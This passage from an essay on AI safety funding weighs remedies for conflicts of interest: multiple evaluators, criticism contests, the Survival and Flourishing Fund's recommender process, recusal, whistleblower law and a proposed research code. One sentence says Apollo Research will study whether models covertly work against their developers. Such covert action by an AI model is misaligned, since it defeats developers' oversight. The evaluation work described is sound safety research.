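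In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will study whether models might covertly work against their developers, while METR will run two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. If the evaluators' subjects overlap, readers can compare their conclusions, and OpenAI would find it harder to dismiss a criticism that several of them shared. The AI Evaluator Forum also recommends using several evaluators, and asks companies to let them say where they disagree. However, OpenAI selected all four groups, and their purposes differ, since Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Although Goodfire is independent of OpenAI, it is not independent of the industry, because Anthropic invested in the start-up in 2025.

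### Prizes for criticism

A contest can pay for criticism without requiring a long relationship between the critic and the funder. In 2022 a contest for criticism of effective altruism attracted 341 entries and paid $120,000 to 31 of them. Top prizes went to Alex Bates, for a review of how GiveWell estimates the cost-effectiveness of charities, and to Jennifer Lin, for a review of Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" forecast, which estimates when powerful AI will arrive partly by comparing computers with the human brain. Cotra wrote the forecast at Open Philanthropy, so Lin was testing an idea that mattered to the funder. But both reviews were about how a model was built, and ConcernedEAs thought the movement already welcomed that kind of criticism.

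In 2023, Open Philanthropy ran an AI Worldviews contest for essays on how soon AI as capable as humans would arrive and how likely such AI was to escape human control and cause a catastrophe. The contest drew 135 entries, and six winners shared $225,000. The two first prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets did not expect transformative AI soon and to one arguing that human evolution gives no reason to expect an AI's abilities to suddenly outpace its good behaviour.

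All six winners argued that advanced AI was further off or less dangerous than many people in the field believed. The awards are good evidence that Open Philanthropy would pay people who doubted its premises, but weaker evidence that their doubts influenced it. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have named any grant it changed because of an entry, and it gave more to AI safety in the following years. Its staff may have read the essays carefully and found them unconvincing, or adjusted an estimate without changing any grants.

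The funder also wrote the questions and supplied the judges. Entrants could argue about when AI would arrive, but none of the questions was about whether Open Philanthropy's grants had made anyone safer. Reducing the funder's control over the agenda would require letting contestants choose their own questions and having outside judges pick the winners.

Prizes also pay little per entry, an average of about $1,670 in the Worldviews contest and $350 in the 2022 contest. At those rates, someone with a salary can write an essay in the evenings but can't spend six months collecting data. Larger contests could help if they first paid a few finalists to develop their ideas, though those finalists would then depend on the judges for their next payment.

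### Many judges, one donor

The Survival and Flourishing Fund tries to bring several opinions into its funding decisions without having several donors. Each of its recommenders estimates how much good each additional amount of money would do at each applicant. Software then simulates the recommenders taking turns to give the next part of their budgets to the applicant where they think it would do the most good. The fund designed the process to favour applicants that greatly excite at least one recommender over those that every recommender likes a little.

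A critic therefore needs one strong supporter rather than a majority. This should reduce the selection effect, provided the recommenders differ in their views. It also brings back the unilateralist's curse, because that one supporter may be wrong. Tallinn can guard against that by declining a recommendation, but then the critic's funding again depends partly on what one donor thinks. And if most recommenders already work on AI risk, they may all have learned the same reasons for rejecting her.

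Lightcone Commons is another place to apply, though the same few donors provided its initial funding. Neither it nor the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) appears to have published a comparison of how critics and other applicants fared. SFF could run one at little cost by asking recommenders from other fields to score the same applications and checking which ones rank differently.

### Disclosure and recusal

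Disclosure lets readers discount a judgement that friendship or money might have influenced, but they may not discount it enough. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers helped other people guess the value of a jar of coins. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose the incentive, and the people they advised did not fully correct for it.

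Giving advice about coins is very different from giving advice about AI strategy, and an adviser with a reputation to protect might behave better than a student in a laboratory. The experiment is still evidence against treating disclosure as a cure. In AI safety, disclosure may be most useful for showing outsiders which decisions to examine more closely. For example, without Open Philanthropy's statement about Karnofsky's engagement, few readers would have known to ask how his fiancée's brother's company had got the grant.

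Recusal is stronger because the conflicted grantmaker takes no part in the decision. That can remove a spouse's or housemate's influence, but a colleague who shares the same assumptions and wants to stay on good terms may make the same choice. Recusal can also exclude the person who best understands the proposal, and Li's study of medical grants suggests that this loss can outweigh the gain. A funder could ask the conflicted person to answer technical questions in writing and let someone else decide. This would work best if the decision-maker did not report to the conflicted person.

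### Anonymous channels and legal protection

Anonymous reporting might help a grantee who is afraid to criticise her funder, provided the details don't give her away. An outside body can reduce that risk by collecting answers from many grantees and publishing only the combined results. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, an American nonprofit, already runs confidential surveys in which grantees compare a foundation with other funders. A foundation could learn from such a survey how many of its grantees were afraid to disagree with it, without learning who they were.

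Anonymous surveys are better for finding out whether people are afraid to criticise than for conveying their arguments. Someone who thinks a whole programme is misguided needs to explain why, and the explanation may identify her. A trusted intermediary could rewrite it and publish the general point. The published version would be somewhat less precise, and readers could not question her, but they could still check any public evidence she used.

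California's SB 53 forbids AI developers to retaliate against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It would not protect a researcher who thinks her company's strategy is foolish but has no violation or specific danger to report. To protect her, lawmakers could limit agreements that stop departing staff from criticising a company. Companies would object that people could then leak trade secrets and call it criticism. A law could ban non-disparagement agreements but still allow confidentiality agreements about technical information, since a former employee can criticise a plan without publishing the model's architecture.

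In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks protection for AI whistleblowers might win enough votes to override a presidential veto (67 in the Senate and up to 290 in the House), though he is less sure of this than of some other measures. Even a strong whistleblower law would do little for a nonprofit researcher who fears losing her grant, since a foundation has no duty to renew it.

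### A code for safety research

Researchers could also change what they expect from a paper, whoever paid for it. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes a code of eight principles. Under the code, researchers would share their plans, code and data, report failures, disclose funding and conflicts, match their claims to the evidence, and keep data and models usable by others. They would also state what remains uncertain, label speculation, and publish attempts to refute their results. For any major safety claim, they would commission at least one "independent, hostile replication".

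The disclosure rule covers access as well as money. An author who could examine a company's private model would have to say which advantages someone trying to replicate the work would lack. For its work at Anthropic, METR would have to describe the missing evidence as far as the company allowed. Where researchers must withhold something, Navaie wants them to list what is missing, the reason, and a date or event that would lead them to reconsider, which would at least tell readers what they could not check.

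Navaie coded ten alignment papers to see how often researchers already follow such norms. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers that cite such a check is 0 to about 28%. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks in more than a token way. He coded the papers alone, and a larger study with a second coder is under way.

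The missing replications are striking, but some may have appeared after the original papers did. It is also unclear whether alignment research is unusually weak without a similar count for other kinds of computer science. In a separate audit of eight papers, coders applied the full scoring scheme with good agreement (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement). This suggests that people can use the code consistently, but not that papers which score well are more often right.

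The code has a gap where funding matters most, because authors who commission the hostile replication themselves can choose a friendly replicator, just as Gujarat's factories could choose a friendly auditor. A journal or an outside fund could choose and pay the replicator instead. Researchers who adopt the code on their own may also fall behind colleagues who publish faster. Navaie treats this as a coordination problem that institutions would have to solve together. Funders could require the code for major claims, but they would need to accept the same requirements when someone tests their own strategies.

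| Remedy | Self-censorship | Selection effect | Agenda-setting | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More large funders | Helps if any one could replace another | Helps only if staff have different views | Helps if priorities differ | Little effect |
| Endowed or long grants | Removes or delays renewal pressure | Depends on who chooses recipients | Helps if recipients pick the questions | Little effect |
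| Funds run by outsiders | Helps people who fear their usual funder | Brings in other views, with other biases | Can pay for neglected questions | Critics have fewer friends among the judges |
| Public funding | Helps unless the state is the target | Depends on reviewers | Can widen or narrow it | Little effect |
| Pooled payment and assigned evaluators | Removes the reward for pleasing a company | Stops companies choosing lenient evaluators | Little effect if companies set the scope | Rotation may help |
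| Criticism contests | Weak help, since entrants still sign their work | Depends on judges | Helps only with open questions | Little effect |
| Many recommenders | Helps if one supporter is enough | Helps if recommenders disagree | Helps somewhat | Recusal still needed |
| Disclosure and recusal | Little effect | Removes close ties, not shared beliefs | Little effect | Helps with known relationships |
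| Anonymous channels | Helps if the details don't identify the critic | No direct effect | No direct effect | Helps while the critic stays anonymous |
| Legal protection | Helps employees more than grantees | No direct effect | No direct effect | Cannot protect friendships |
| Research code | Makes criticism routine | Hostile replication helps if outsiders choose the replicator | Little effect | May make criticism feel less personal |
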